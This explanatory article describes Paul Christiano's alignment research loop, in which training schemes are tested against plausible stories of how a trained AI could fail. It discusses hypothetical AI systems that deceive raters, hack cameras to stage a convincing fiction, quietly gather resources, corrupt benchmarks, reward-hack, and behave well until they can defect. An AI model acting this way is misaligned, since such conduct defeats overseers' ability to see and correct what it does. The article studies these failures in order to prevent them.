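# The plausible failure story as a test of AI alignment proposals

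## How the research loop works

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that try to do what people want. In some theoretical work on alignment, a researcher proposes a way of training an AI, looks for a plausible story of how the trained AI could still deceive or resist people, and then revises the proposal to address it. Paul Christiano, who ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI before moving to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described this in 2021 as his usual way of working.

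A failure story is an account of how what the model learned leads to harm. It counts against the training scheme if it is plausible, even if it is unlikely. Plausible means roughly that someone could fill in the details without contradicting known facts.

### What training leaves open

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Engineers choose a loss function, which scores how badly the network does on a set of training examples. They then run gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss and makes that change. In reinforcement learning, the score comes from a reward for the network's actions. In both cases, engineers choose the score and the data but not the computation that the network ends up doing, and they usually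 cannot work out what it is from the finished parameters.

Many different settings of the parameters can fit the same data equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a general problem for the field. Even the arbitrary choices made in training, which are set by a number called the random seed, affect the resulting model. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares how models trained from different seeds predict each word fragment. After a brief uniform phase, the models' predictions rapidly became more alike, then rapidly less alike, and then, only in the larger models, slowly more alike again. The models agreed more on common words than on rare ones.

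Models that agree on the training data can also differ on new inputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still navigate, but it had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the same problem in mazes, where agents learn to seek an object of a particular colour and shape. An agent can earn a high reward in training by seeking the colour, the shape or both, so someone has to test it in a new maze to find out which it learned.

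### Egregious misalignment and competitiveness

Christiano's loop is about egregious misalignment, his term for a failure in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Neither the coin-collecting agent nor an assistant that gives bad advice qualifies. Christiano sees egregious misalignment as an extreme and rather strange way for a system to go wrong. He has compared it to badly insecure software, which may be common but still results from an avoidable design mistake. Some readers thought this far too mild because they expect deception and resistance from optimising hard for almost any goal. The failure is also no longer hypothetical. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* reports that reinforcement learning environments built for production models have led to egregious misalignment where reward hacking was present, meaning that the model could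 score well by cheating.

Safety is only half of what a scheme has to deliver. If the safe version of an AI is much slower or weaker than the ordinary one, everyone who builds AI will feel pressure to drop it and take their chances. Christiano therefore compares each scheme with an unaligned benchmark, the ordinary training method with no safety measures. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ARC's report on training a model to report what it knows, describe the benchmark by three ingredients: a network M with parameters θ, a loss function L(θ), and an optimisation algorithm that selects θ to make L(θ) small. The safe version may have a modified network and a modified training procedure, but it should

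- need a similar amount of computation to train
- run in similar time once trained
- reach a similar loss on the original task.

A scheme that does this is competitive. Ideally, in their view, the extra resources it needs would grow more slowly than the resources the benchmark needs.

### The steps

Christiano keeps a list of possible schemes and a list of stories about how each could fail. He chooses his next step based on where he is stuck.

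1. He proposes a scheme that deals with the failures he already knows about.
2. He looks for a plausible story in which the scheme yields an AI that is either egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive. One such story rules the scheme out. If he has a whole family of schemes and no story against it yet, he tries to defeat the family in one go.
3. If no story comes to mind, he fills in more of the scheme. A vague proposal is hard to attack, and the more concrete it gets the easier it is to see how it would fail.
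4. If every scheme looks doomed, he tries to invent a new one, using the existing stories as a list of situations it must handle.
5. If he cannot think of a new scheme, he goes back to the stories and makes them more concrete. Some may turn out to be inconsistent. He may also adopt a stated assumption about the world that would make alignment possible, and throw out the stories that violate it. His example is the strategy-stealing assumption, on which people can copy any strategy that an unaligned AI might use to gain influence, and use it for their own ends.
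6. If the stories survive that too, he tries to merge them into a single story about why alignment might be impossible.

In December 2021 Christiano described the day-to-day work to Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP. A story usually starts as a few lines of simplified code that a network might have learned to execute, often with question marks where details are missing. Christiano adds a sketch of the world in which that code performs well, and an assumption about gradient descent that fits the evidence, for instance that it finds the simplest program reaching a given loss. Then he cuts the story down to the fewest parts that still lead to disaster. He looks for a fix, which at first only has to work for that one case. Most often the fix is a new objective for gradient descent to minimise, with a description of the better program he hopes training would find instead. In principle,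 the next step is to find one algorithm that handles all the cases so far, but he called that step mostly a formality at this stage, and he had spent the previous three months on a single case.

One of two successful outcomes would be a precise scheme for which nobody can find a failure story after trying hard. In 2021 Christiano put the chance of reaching this outcome at 25–50%. Once researchers have such a scheme, they switch to trying to explain why no failure story can exist.

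The other is a hard case, a simple situation in which egregious misalignment seems unavoidable and someone can say what causes it. Christiano considers this a very good consolation prize because it might show which facts about real AI systems any working scheme would have to rely on. He also thinks it is realistic, because he believes people in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn clearly why they can't. Nancy Lynch, a theorist of distributed computing, has described her work on impossibility proofs in similar terms. She says she alternated between working on the proof and looking for an algorithm that would refute it, switching whenever she got stuck.

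*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) attempts a negative result of this sort. It defines a condition called goal-environment ambiguity, in which two goals produce the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour elsewhere. One of its lemmas is that training under this condition may yield an agent that keeps its abilities but pursues the wrong goal in new situations. This lemma applies well beyond the problem in the title. The lemma alone shows that the danger exists, but Christiano's hard case also requires an explanation of why no practical change to the training removes it.

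### A scheme built on human ratings

Christiano's simplest example is a scheme he had already used in 2018 as an unaligned benchmark. An AI observes the world through cameras and acts on it through motors. Its designers train a model to predict what the cameras will show if the AI takes a given sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the designers train another network to predict the ratings. When the AI is in use, a planner searches for the actions whose predicted video would earn the highest rating. In the 2018 version, the planner works roughly like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which looks ahead through possible moves and uses the results to improve its first guesses about which moves are good.

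The failure story begins with a predictor that models the world better than the raters do. Some plans will then gain influence in ways that are clear from the predictor's internal picture of events but invisible to a person watching the video. Enough influence makes it possible to hack the cameras so that they show a convincing fiction. A planner can control what a camera shows far more freely than it can control the world itself, so the best fiction can look much better than any future the planner could bring about. Because the planner searches for whatever looks best, it picks a plan that covertly gathers resources and uses them to stage the fiction.

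All of this can happen while the search works exactly as designed, and a more powerful search is better at finding plans that people cannot detect.

Christiano tested the story by making it more specific. Perhaps the plan alters some configuration files, which opens a security hole that no human reviewer would understand, and sends an innocuous-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. Perhaps the AI's job is to design a computing cluster, and it corrupts the benchmarks that its designers use to estimate the cluster's performance. The designers might also spend 10% of their training budget on having people rate the current planner's behaviour. He found nothing in the story that contradicted what he knew. He thought such a failure was pretty likely eventually, but far from certain and possibly a long way off. The scheme still fails under the rules of the loop, because the story only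 has to be plausible.

Christiano and colleagues think the obvious replies, more cameras and more attentive raters, are sensible precautions, but they would not rely on either. They consider it dangerous to depend on continually adding sensors for protection against one's own AI, and extra sensors may stop helping once the plans are sophisticated enough.

The 2018 scheme has another weakness. Its training is loose enough that many planners with the wrong goals would also have earned good ratings. Some would have earned them because appearing helpful served those goals, and such a planner could behave well until it had the chance to do something else.

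### Adding AI assistants

In the camera story, the raters fail because they cannot follow the plan. AI assistants might follow it for them and point out, for example, that the innocuous-looking email is going to an attacker. Researchers have proposed several ways to train such assistants safely. In iterated amplification, a person works on a task with the help of AI assistants, researchers use the results to train a stronger assistant, and the process repeats. In debate, AIs argue about the right answer in front of a human judge. Christiano and colleagues describe all of these proposals as training AIs only on tasks that people can break into subtasks, and those into smaller subtasks, until a human can evaluate the smallest ones directly.

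That gives a rough upper limit on what the assistants can do, and the next failure story depends on it. Searching for an answer is easy to split up, because if one person can recognise a good answer, a large enough crowd can find it by trying many candidates. Learning about the world is harder to split up. Christiano's example in the interview with Filan was the height of the Eiffel Tower. Splitting the question into simpler ones won't produce the number, and eventually somebody has to go and look. Gradient descent puts many facts like this into a network. The finished network may contain the tower's height without being able to find it out again, so the work of learning it does not divide into tasks that the network could do as an assistant.

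Suppose an AI has learned to model the world from a huge amount of video. Gradient descent tried many possible models of physics and settled on a good one, which predicts both what cameras will show and what happens off screen, such as what code is running on a particular computer. The off-screen predictions are economically useful and have no close substitute. Finding the model took far more computation than the AI can perform when it runs, and the intermediate results were too many and too complicated to store in its weights. The designers have no way to break that search into pieces for an assistant or a debater.

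If they leave the model out because they cannot check it, their AI is no longer competitive. If they use it, the planner may find a plan in which off-screen computers hack the cameras. The raters would then see a good future on the video, and their assistants would have no access to the off-screen facts that would expose the hack. Amplification and debate therefore either leave the AI uncompetitive or fail to catch such a plan.

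Christiano calls what the assistants lack "inaccessible information." He counts information as accessible if people can check it using other accessible information, or if the simplest model that provides some accessible information also provides it. Anything that can't be reached by applying these rules repeatedly is inaccessible. For example, what Alice will say tomorrow is accessible because people can wait and see, but what she is thinking may not be, even when a model has to represent her thoughts to predict her words. Similarly, a bank statement is accessible, but who effectively controls the account may not be.

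He doubts that people could do without such information. He asks the reader to imagine a company that makes every decision by running trials on easily measured quantities. Its code would become impossible to maintain, and it would lose customers' goodwill and get into trouble with regulators, all while the measurements looked fine. An AI restricted to checkable facts might lose to its rivals in a similar way. The comparison supports the claim about competitiveness but doesn't prove it, because how much valuable knowledge is inaccessible depends on what future models learn and how.

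Deciding when to give up on a scheme is partly a matter of judgement. One reader pointed out that people had raised similar worries about amplification years earlier, such as that a team whose members each know only one language could not reproduce a machine translator. Christiano agreed that he had probably always had some story about how amplification could fail. But until mid-2017 he had thought that something like it might work without too many big changes, and he saw no clear line between changing a scheme heavily and replacing it. His next candidate was imitative generalization, which searches for a model of the world that people can understand well enough to use themselves.

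### Why paper comes first

Christiano has three main reasons for working this way. First, thinking of one story in which an algorithm fails is often easier than establishing how it behaves in practice, so each round is quick. Second, the stories can use very simple or extreme cases, because the scheme is supposed to work in those too. Third, a scheme that survives a wide range of imagined cases has a good chance of working on future AI, even though nobody knows what that AI will look like or how fast it will arrive. Christiano and colleagues add that some failures are hard to study now because present models are too weak, and that people may urgently need the answers soon after experiments become easy.

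One objection to the first of these reasons is that a researcher must rule out every plausible failure story before accepting a scheme, which may require the same understanding of the scheme's behaviour that the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Christiano replied that speed matters while schemes are still failing, which he expected to continue for a long time. He left open how close a scheme would be to working in reality once researchers could find no more failure stories. The loop is therefore a fast way to reject schemes, but it gives weaker grounds for trusting one that survives, and those grounds depend on how good the researchers are at imagining failures.

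Christiano expected a lot from experiments after that point, and didn't expect a proof of safety. At best, he wrote, there would be convincing arguments and some years of trying and failing to find a failure story. Experiments would have to measure the quantities on which a scheme depends. An argument on paper might show that the safe version needs only a bounded amount of resources beyond the benchmark, but it matters a great deal whether it needs 1.01 times as much or 101 times. Experiments may also reveal failures that nobody had thought of, or places where real training differs from the version on paper. Researchers would also have to collect data and write and debug code. Christiano thought this applied work would eventually be orders of magnitude larger than the theory, even if the theory went very well. He wanted to pursue both at once, partly because he saw perhaps a 50% chance that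 no big theoretical insight was coming and that empirical work was all that mattered.

### An earlier version of the idea

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had defended a related practice in 2015, in Arbital's *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties*. He was concerned about an AI that behaves well until it reaches some threshold of ability and less well beyond it. In some of these cases the AI has no prior intention to change, so even a complete view of its earlier thoughts would give no warning. He argued that researchers who only observe their systems will miss such problems, and that a single real case would be enough to show that somebody has to work them out in advance.

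The page also records the complaint that many of the problems foreseen this way have no explicit model behind them. For example, nobody had described a particular level of ability at which a poor understanding of self-referential reasoning would lead to catastrophe. Christiano's loop partly addresses that complaint, because each story has to include what the model learned and how that leads to a specific harm.

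Christiano and colleagues acknowledge the connection and list the differences. They care more about the daily process of producing research than about its underlying philosophy, and they want the method to serve the role of proof in theoretical fields and experiment in empirical ones. They do not claim that the method is necessary for aligning powerful AI. They are also more open to "weird" counterexamples, meaning cases that seem plausible but unlikely.

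## What makes a failure story plausible

One plausible failure story is enough to rule out a scheme, so the results of the loop depend on what counts as plausible. Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021), the blog post that introduced the loop, does not formally define "plausible". In the comments below the post, Christiano called a story plausible if there is a plausible way to fill in all the details, and he required the completed story to be consistent with everything he knows.

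The requirement of consistency gives the definition of "plausible" content, even though the definition uses the word itself. A story S is plausible if some set of details D exists such that S, D and K could all be true together, where K is what the researcher knows, including any stated assumptions. Nobody has to believe D, or even write it out in full. Sometimes Christiano has an argument that suitable details must exist, for instance that a big enough network could certainly compute some quantity, without knowing how it would do so. At other times he is just fairly convinced, for heuristic reasons, that they exist.

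Nobody can check a story against everything they know, so it matters who has to do the checking. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and the creator of the Alignment Newsletter, asked Christiano how he could tell that a story was compelling enough to send him back to designing schemes. Christiano replied that he treats a story as "plausible until proven implausible", and called this a pretty low bar. Whoever defends the scheme therefore has to show that the story contradicts something known. They can't reject it just because nobody has seen such a failure, since the scheme is meant for future systems that nobody has seen either.

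### Between likely and possible

A plausible story can be very unlikely, so the low probability of a detailed story is no objection to it. Showing that a story is plausible usually means adding detail, which makes the story less likely. For example, the version of the camera story in which the AI alters configuration files and emails an outside attacker is less probable than the bare claim that the AI somehow fools its raters, because it is only one of many ways to fool them. But once somebody has written out that version and found nothing wrong with it, there is better reason to think that the bare claim could come true.

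A plausible failure story has to be more than logically possible. For example, it is logically possible for gradient descent to settle on a complicated, harmful model when a simpler one scores better and is easier to reach. But a story that depends on this would contradict what people know about training, so the defender could reject it.

One reader of *My research methodology* tried to place the test on a scale of five standards, each stricter than the last:

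- Naive alignment asks only for a story about how the scheme works.
- Typical-case alignment asks researchers to try hard to think of failures, and accepts the scheme if failure still doesn't seem the most likely outcome.
- Worst-case alignment, which the reader took to be Christiano's standard, accepts the scheme only if they can't think of any plausible failure.
- Ordinary paranoia accepts it only if they can't think of any failure that is logically and physically possible.
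- A security mindset also demands a written argument that the scheme won't fail, with concrete premises that are each highly likely to be true.

The reader then pointed out that the middle standard becomes ordinary paranoia under a loose enough notion of plausibility and typical-case alignment under a strict enough one.

Christiano agreed that there is a spectrum and saw no need to draw a firm line on it. He did not think worst-case alignment and ordinary paranoia were very different. As schemes improve, he said, the most plausible remaining failure should become less plausible, and the goal is to make it obviously and completely implausible. He saw the written argument as a later stopping point in the same direction, and expected experiments to replace more and more of the theory as researchers went further.

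This reply works well for a researcher who is improving one scheme over time. It helps less when two researchers disagree about a story in the middle of the spectrum, because one will keep working on the scheme and the other will drop it.

Another commenter put the whole loop in logical form, which makes it easier to see what the choice of standard does. The researcher wants to establish a claim of the shape

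∃x ∀y P(x, y)

where x is a scheme, y is a plausible world, and P(x, y) means that the scheme is safe in that world. The claim is hard to settle directly because it has two quantifiers. The loop deals with one at a time. The researcher looks for a world y in which the current scheme fails, and then for a scheme x that is safe in every world found so far, a list short enough to go through case by case. Research on programming languages uses the same technique, under names such as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis.

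The standard of plausibility determines which worlds y can range over. A looser standard admits more worlds, so fewer schemes can be safe in all of them. A program can often do the search for y in the software version and show that no counterexample remains, but in Christiano's version people do the search, and they may stop only because they have run out of ideas.

### What the test excludes

A story fails the test if its parts can't all be true. The first version of the story about atoms below had this defect.

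A story also fails if it conflicts with known facts about the world or about machine learning. When Christiano attacks a story, he usually begins with its claim about what the model learned. The model must behave well on the training data but be capable of doing something terrible elsewhere. He then looks for a rival model that does even better in training, or that gradient descent would find more readily. If there is one, the story has the wrong model. For example, a story in which the coin-collecting agent learns to go to one spot passes this check if the coin is always there during training, because going to the spot earns as much reward as seeking the coin. If the designers had moved the coin around during training, an agent that always went to the same spot would have scored badly, and the story would fail the check.

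Finally, Christiano rules out stories in which the model is too weak, because he sees no need to solve alignment for models that can't speak natural language or understand roughly what people want. A storyteller may give the model very simple inner workings, such as a program that simulates physics or one that draws logical deductions from a set of axioms, but must imagine that the program is very capable. A disaster that happens only because the model misunderstood a plain instruction wouldn't count. It is disputed whether conclusions about such simple programs apply to real networks.

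A strange failure story can still count against a proposal. Christiano thinks it is extremely hard to tell a completely concrete and realistic story, and he expects stories to feel odder as people add detail. He accepts this unless a story contradicts a clear assumption about reality that an alignment scheme might want to rely on. In that case, he wants people to state the assumption and explain precisely why the story's lack of realism excuses the scheme's failure.

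### Testing a story by adding detail

The main way to find a contradiction in a failure story is to make the story more concrete. Some parts can be made completely precise. For example, if the model is supposed to reason by deduction, the storyteller may be able to specify the formal language it uses, the order in which it searches for proofs, and why this leads to misalignment in a toy scenario.

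The camera story, however, needs a plan that people can't understand, so nobody can describe that plan in full. One commenter on *My research methodology* got around this by making both the AI and its overseers less intelligent. In the commenter's version, some very dumb goblins build an AI about as intelligent as an average human and put it in charge of a robot in a room full of flat-pack furniture. The goblins watch predicted videos and give high ratings to those in which more furniture gets built. But they have poor object permanence, so if something blocks their view for a couple of minutes, they don't notice that a different piece of furniture has appeared. The AI finds a plan in which it turns off its camera eyes, drags in finished furniture from the office next door, and turns the cameras on again. The goblins conclude that the AI can create furniture by magic, and they keep replacing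 the office furniture without knowing why it disappears.

A human reader can follow every step of this plan and see that the goblins could not. That supports the part of the camera story that is hardest to picture, in which raters reward a plan because they don't understand it. It gives less support to the rest, because the goblins' AI causes havoc by moving things around pointlessly but does not gather resources for a larger deception or resist correction. The story would need those steps to end in egregious misalignment.

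### The story about atoms

Christiano's fullest example of the test is a story against imitative generalization, the scheme he turned to after amplification. Beth Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021), based on work with Christiano at OpenAI, explains the scheme with photographs of dogs. Suppose the labellers don't know what a husky looks like. They have labelled photographs in which every husky is standing on snow, and unlabelled photographs in which some huskies are on grass. A network trained in the usual way may learn that a lot of white pixels in the bottom half of the picture means "husky", a rule that fits the labelled photographs perfectly but misses huskies on grass.

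A person would find that rule absurd as an account of what the word means. Imitative generalization tries to make use of this judgement. The designers search for a set of written instructions, z, such as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf". They choose the z with the highest value of

score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

Here P(z) is how probable people find the instructions z before seeing any data. P(y | x, z) is how probable they find the label y for the photograph x if they assume the instructions are right, and the sum runs over all the labelled photographs. Asking people about every candidate z would take too long, so the designers train models to imitate their judgements. In practice, people would mostly compare pairs of candidates. Once the search finds the best z, people use it to label the new photographs, and the designers train a final model to imitate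 those labels.

The instructions could also be a neural network with notes attached, such as a note that neuron 327 responds to dog ears, and people would judge whether the notes fit the network's structure. Barnes considers the choice of format a core difficulty and calls the approach more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Christiano likewise treats it as a family of schemes, and his failure story is about the family as a whole.

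He hopes it will uncover the off-screen facts that amplification could not. If people predicted the next pixel of a video with a model they understood, they might also be able to use that model to work out whether someone had hacked the camera.

#### The first version

In the story, the AI learns an extremely low-level model of the world, in terms of things like atoms. It predicts human behaviour by simulating the atoms people are made of. The simulation includes the computer that stores the training data, and the data happens to be easy to read off the simulated computer. The AI learns how to read the data this way and nothing else about how atoms relate to larger things.

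People now look for a z that lets them predict the video. It has to include all of the low-level facts, because the prediction depends on them. Let h be an additional statement that explains which arrangements of atoms are people, cameras or computer viruses. This is the statement that people would need in order to find out about a hacked camera. But z already predicts the data without it, so adding h leaves the sum in the score unchanged. It changes only the first term:

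score(z and h) − score(z) = log P(h | z) ≤ 0

The difference is zero only if people were already certain of h given z. If they gave h a 1 in 1,000 chance, adding it brings a penalty of about 6.9 in natural logarithms and no benefit, so the search leaves it out. In the husky example, by contrast, the benefit of the sentence about wolves outweighs its penalty because people label the photographs better when they have it.

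This leaves people with a description of the world that predicts every pixel but doesn't give them the information they want. Christiano could then either look for a way to change the scheme to handle the story or check whether the story was plausible.

#### The contradiction and the repair

He checked and found that the first version of the story was inconsistent in a way that more detail couldn't fix. A computer can't run a detailed physics simulation that includes itself, because it would have to track every one of its own atoms, and everything else in the scene, using only those atoms. The story couldn't leave the computer out of the simulation either, because the AI reads its data from that computer.

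Any real AI has to deal with some parts of the world in a rough, high-level way, but its concepts could still be lower-level than the ones people are used to. More realistically, Christiano says, they could be simpler than atoms and just alien. The same difficulty then returns, because calculating the score doesn't depend on atoms. It requires only that z predict the data without the translation into human concepts.

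He allowed that further work might reveal other inconsistencies, or a conflict with something known about machine learning. But he had thought about the failure enough to believe it could probably happen, so he went back to improving or replacing the scheme. Finding a contradiction in a failure story may therefore do little to defend a scheme. Here it ruled out only one version of the story, and a defender who had stopped there would have kept a scheme with the same flaw.

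#### What an alien model might look like

In June 2021, Christiano worked through this kind of mismatch between a person's model of the world and an AI's in *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*. In one example, the person thinks of the world as a set of rigid objects, so it makes sense to ask how many are in a bag, but the AI's model has small parts that can gradually join a whole or separate from it. In another, the person treats "tree" as a basic category, while the AI sorts plants and animals in some other way. To answer a question in human terms, the AI needs a map c from its own states of the world to the human ones. The map might group parts into objects, for instance, and it might be quite complicated.

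Christiano doesn't think human cognition works as it does in this setup, but he believes the setup still points to a difficulty that would exist in more realistic cases.

Adding detail weakened one of the two failures Christiano considered there. Even a correct map loses information, because the human model may have no place for some of what the AI knows. Suppose the AI plans to build tiny machines unlike anything people have a concept for. After translation, people appear to be in control, but computers made of the tiny machines are steering the future. Christiano had expected this to be a severe problem, but then he considered what the machines would have to do to cause trouble. They might slightly bias events in people's brains that would otherwise be random, so that people eventually choose to make more paperclips. If the AI understands that the events lean towards paperclips, people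 could in principle learn that fact without understanding how the machines work. He tentatively concluded that events people can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences that people do understand, so the lost information was probably not a fundamental obstacle as long as people could otherwise keep up with their AI.

The other failure survived, and Christiano and colleagues later took it up in the ELK report. In this failure, training may produce an AI that works out what a person watching the video would believe and never uses the correct map. Even here, he described parts of his argument as shaky and recommended spending a good amount of time on specific examples to confirm that the abstract story was basically right. So a story can be plausible enough to guide the work even when its author thinks it still needs checking.

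#### A reader's doubt

One commenter on *My research methodology* couldn't see how the story about atoms leads to egregious misalignment. The commenter argued that people would notice they couldn't use the model to predict the high-level things they care about. They could then have the AI search for a better model, so they would never use the bad one to choose plans.

The doubt is fair, because Christiano's version stops at a useless description and leaves out the harm. The rules of the loop suggest an answer, though, since a story also counts if it makes the scheme uncompetitive. If people repeat the search with the same score, they will get the same sort of model, because the score favours it. If they refuse to use any such model, they give up predictions that their rivals will have. If they use it anyway, they face the failure in the camera story. A later review of the post also summarises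 the argument against imitative generalization as an argument that the scheme is uncompetitive. The commenter's question still shows that people have to change the score and can't just run the search again.

### How much detail is enough

The stories so far include a fair amount of detail about what the model learned, and Shah asked why they needed it. In a draft summary of *My research methodology* for his newsletter, he commented that he couldn't tell how Christiano moved between the two steps of the loop. Shah's central reason to worry about AI was that nobody can fully control what patterns of thought an algorithm learns or how those patterns behave in new circumstances. It seemed to him that one could raise this objection against any scheme.

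Christiano answered that this was the wrong kind of thing to be a story, because a story describes how something bad happens and so has to end with it happening. He granted that one could begin with a trivial story, in which the algorithm doesn't work and then everybody dies. He then tries to find out whether that story is plausible by asking how the model is thinking and why that leads it to kill people. He backtracks if the details he adds contradict each other. Once he is fairly convinced that the rest could be filled in somehow, he looks for a new scheme or a new assumption.

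Shah then tried to meet this demand with a general template. He assumed an agent that can take a wide enough range of actions to do real damage. His story had four steps:

1. People train a model M to do a task X, using an algorithm A.
2. When they design A, they fail to consider some circumstance C.
3. The model learns a heuristic H that works in every circumstance they did consider and fails in C.
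4. C happens in the real world, and the model does something disastrous.

He thought that only a proof covering every possible circumstance could exclude this, and that such a proof was nearly impossible to get. To illustrate the template, he pointed to human thinking, which is good in some domains and has to adapt in others, as it did when people took up protein folding or when COVID-19 arrived. Sometimes it can't adapt at all. For example, a person teleported to a universe with different physics would die immediately.

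Shah admitted that he usually couldn't fill in the letters. The designers, especially with AI assistants, can presumably think of anything he can. He didn't argue that the story was probable, but it seemed to meet Christiano's own definition, since there is surely some way to fill in the rest that is consistent with everything anybody knows.

Christiano said the template was basically where he starts, and that he then asks what it is about H and C that makes the model kill people. He agreed that going further takes discretion, because the trivial stories are "certainly plausible" and nothing in the definition requires it. At the other extreme, insisting on detail until the story specified the entire model would be hopeless for a network with a billion parameters, because settling them one at a time would take far too long. His compromise is to press for more detail on any point, but only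 a bounded number of times before he has to admit that the story seems plausible enough.

The exchange shows that Christiano's test requires more than the definition of plausibility. The person telling the story has to say what the model learned and how that leads to harm before the defender of the scheme has to find a contradiction.

This extra requirement is justified because Shah's template applies equally to every scheme, so it can't help anyone choose between two of them. It doesn't help with repairs either, because C is by definition something that nobody has thought of. Once someone names a particular C, the designers can consider it and add it to the list of cases the next scheme has to handle. The requirement's drawback is that Shah's worry may well be correct, and a scheme can handle every story that people manage to tell in detail and still fail in a circumstance they never imagined.

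Another reader's story, which applies to every scheme that relies on helper models, falls between the template and the story about atoms. Suppose no model is both useful enough to help with alignment at a competitive cost and weak or simple enough for researchers to be sure of it without other helpers. At some point researchers will then train a misaligned helper and have no way to catch it. The reader compared this with evolution, which apparently produced no creature that met both conditions on the way from the first mammal to humans. The story describes a specific circumstance that leads to failure, which is useful because designers can then look for a first helper that they can check unaided. But it leaves out what the helper learned and why that makes it dangerous, so by the standard in Christiano's reply to Shah it is a starting point that needs more work.

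### What is left to judgement

The researcher has to choose which details of a story to question. Christiano found the flaw in the story about atoms by asking whether a computer could run the simulation. Someone who had asked only about the human ratings might have missed it and rejected the scheme because of an impossible story. That mistake would have mattered little here, since the repaired story leads to the same verdict, but a repair may not always exist. The researcher also has to decide when to stop, and Christiano doesn't specify how many steps his limit allows. Whether a story is judged to contradict known facts also depends on what the researcher knows. A specialist in how networks learn may see at once that gradient descent would never produce the model in a story that seems plausible to everyone else.

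In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes the statement of his problem as incredibly imprecise, in part because it leaves the meaning of "plausible story" unclear. He considers this imprecision one big reason to be more sceptical about alignment than about other theoretical problems. But he doesn't think full precision is essential to solving such problems, and he feels that there is some precise problem underneath that people are trying to find. A later review of the post praises it for making clear which parts are technical and which are judgement calls. The reviewer counts the standard for a plausible failure story as a judgement call, along with the standards for when an algorithm is precise enough and when it is doomed.

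Shah ended the exchange by saying he didn't think he could reproduce Christiano's intuitions yet. He was commenting on his own ability, not the quality of the method. He strongly supported the general approach and liked having a definite algorithm in mind when reasoning about alignment. His difficulty is still significant, because Christiano and colleagues want the method to serve the purpose that proof and experiment serve in other fields, and a proof is valuable partly because a trained stranger can check it and reach the same verdict. Shah is only one reader, but he knew the subject and had read the post closely enough to summarise it, and he was unsure how to apply its central test.

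These verdicts involve judgement, but once a story is written in enough detail, other people can check it for contradictions. For example, anyone can follow the reason why a computer can't simulate all of its own atoms. Ben Pace, who curated the post for the forum LessWrong, asked people to do more of this by writing arguments for and against the stories about imitative generalization, or by filling in their details until it was clearer whether they held up. Judgement matters more in finding the stories and deciding when to stop questioning them, and both are harder to share with others.

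Some of that skill comes with practice. Christiano says that people learn to tell vague stories by repeatedly making them precise, which gives them a sense of what the precise version would look like. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, an essay based mostly on long conversations with him, notes that his post and the ELK report both lack detail about the steps beyond proposing solutions and generating counterexamples. It advises researchers to work out by hand what they would want to happen in many particular cases, including some simple enough to write down formally, and to let these cases shape their intuition. Once they have a precise algorithm and a precise idea of what it should do, finding a case where it fails is generally much easier than the rest of the work. But the essay gives no detailed examples of finding such failures, on the grounds that they would all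 need too much context. Newcomers probably have to learn this part by working through cases with someone who already does it.

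## How plausible cases differ from all possible cases

Christiano describes his aim as solving alignment in the worst case, a phrase with an exact meaning in theoretical computer science. In full worst-case analysis, a researcher precisely defines a set of inputs, and an algorithm has to work on every one, however unusual. Christiano's loop also requires a scheme to work in every case, but the cases are plausible worlds, a set nobody can define precisely.

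### An algorithm that must work on every graph

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with edges joining some of them. Suppose an algorithm has to visit every node of a connected graph by following a randomly chosen edge from its current node at each move. On a graph of 2,000 nodes with an edge between every pair, this takes about 16,000 moves on average.

Christiano's example of a hard case for a graph algorithm is a graph of two densely connected clusters with only two edges between them. Suppose each cluster has 1,000 nodes, with an edge between every pair inside it. To leave the first cluster, the algorithm has to be at one of the two nodes with an edge to the other side, and then has to pick that edge out of 1,000. The chance of crossing on any given move is about

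(2/1,000) × (1/1,000) = 1/500,000

so the algorithm needs about 500,000 moves on average just to reach the second cluster. Such a graph might never come up in practice, but it still counts against the algorithm.

In the hard case, the algorithm wastes time on nodes it has already seen, which suggests a repair. A better algorithm marks each node it visits, moves to an unmarked neighbour whenever there is one, and otherwise steps back the way it came. On a connected graph with N nodes, it needs at most 2(N − 1) moves, because it first enters each node except the starting one along a single edge and uses that edge at most once more, to step back. It visits every node because it never steps back from a node that still has an unmarked neighbour. This argument covers infinitely many graphs, including ones nobody has drawn. For 2,000 nodes, the limit is 3,998 moves, with or without clusters.

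### The same demand for worlds

If I is the set of inputs, full worst-case analysis asks for an algorithm x that works on every input i:

∃x ∀i ∈ I: Works(x, i)

To write Christiano's standard in the same way, it helps to separate the stated assumptions, A, from the rest of what the researcher knows, K. Let W(K, A) be the set of worlds that are consistent with both. The researcher wants a scheme x that is safe in every such world y:

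∃x ∀y ∈ W(K, A): P(x, y)

Each further assumption a can only shrink the set of worlds:

W(K, A ∪ {a}) ⊆ W(K, A)

This holds because any world that satisfies the longer list of assumptions also satisfies the shorter one. Schemes that passed before still pass, and some that failed may now pass. But the researcher learns nothing about worlds where a is false, and the real world may be one of them. At the extreme, someone could assume that the scheme is safe, which would remove every counterexample but show nothing about whether the scheme is safe.

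Christiano also wants one scheme that works in all the worlds. Finding a different scheme for each world would be easier, and would be enough if people could learn which world they were in before they had to choose. But most techniques for avoiding egregious misalignment depend on detailed facts about what networks learn and how this changes as they grow, and Christiano would rather not wait for those facts.

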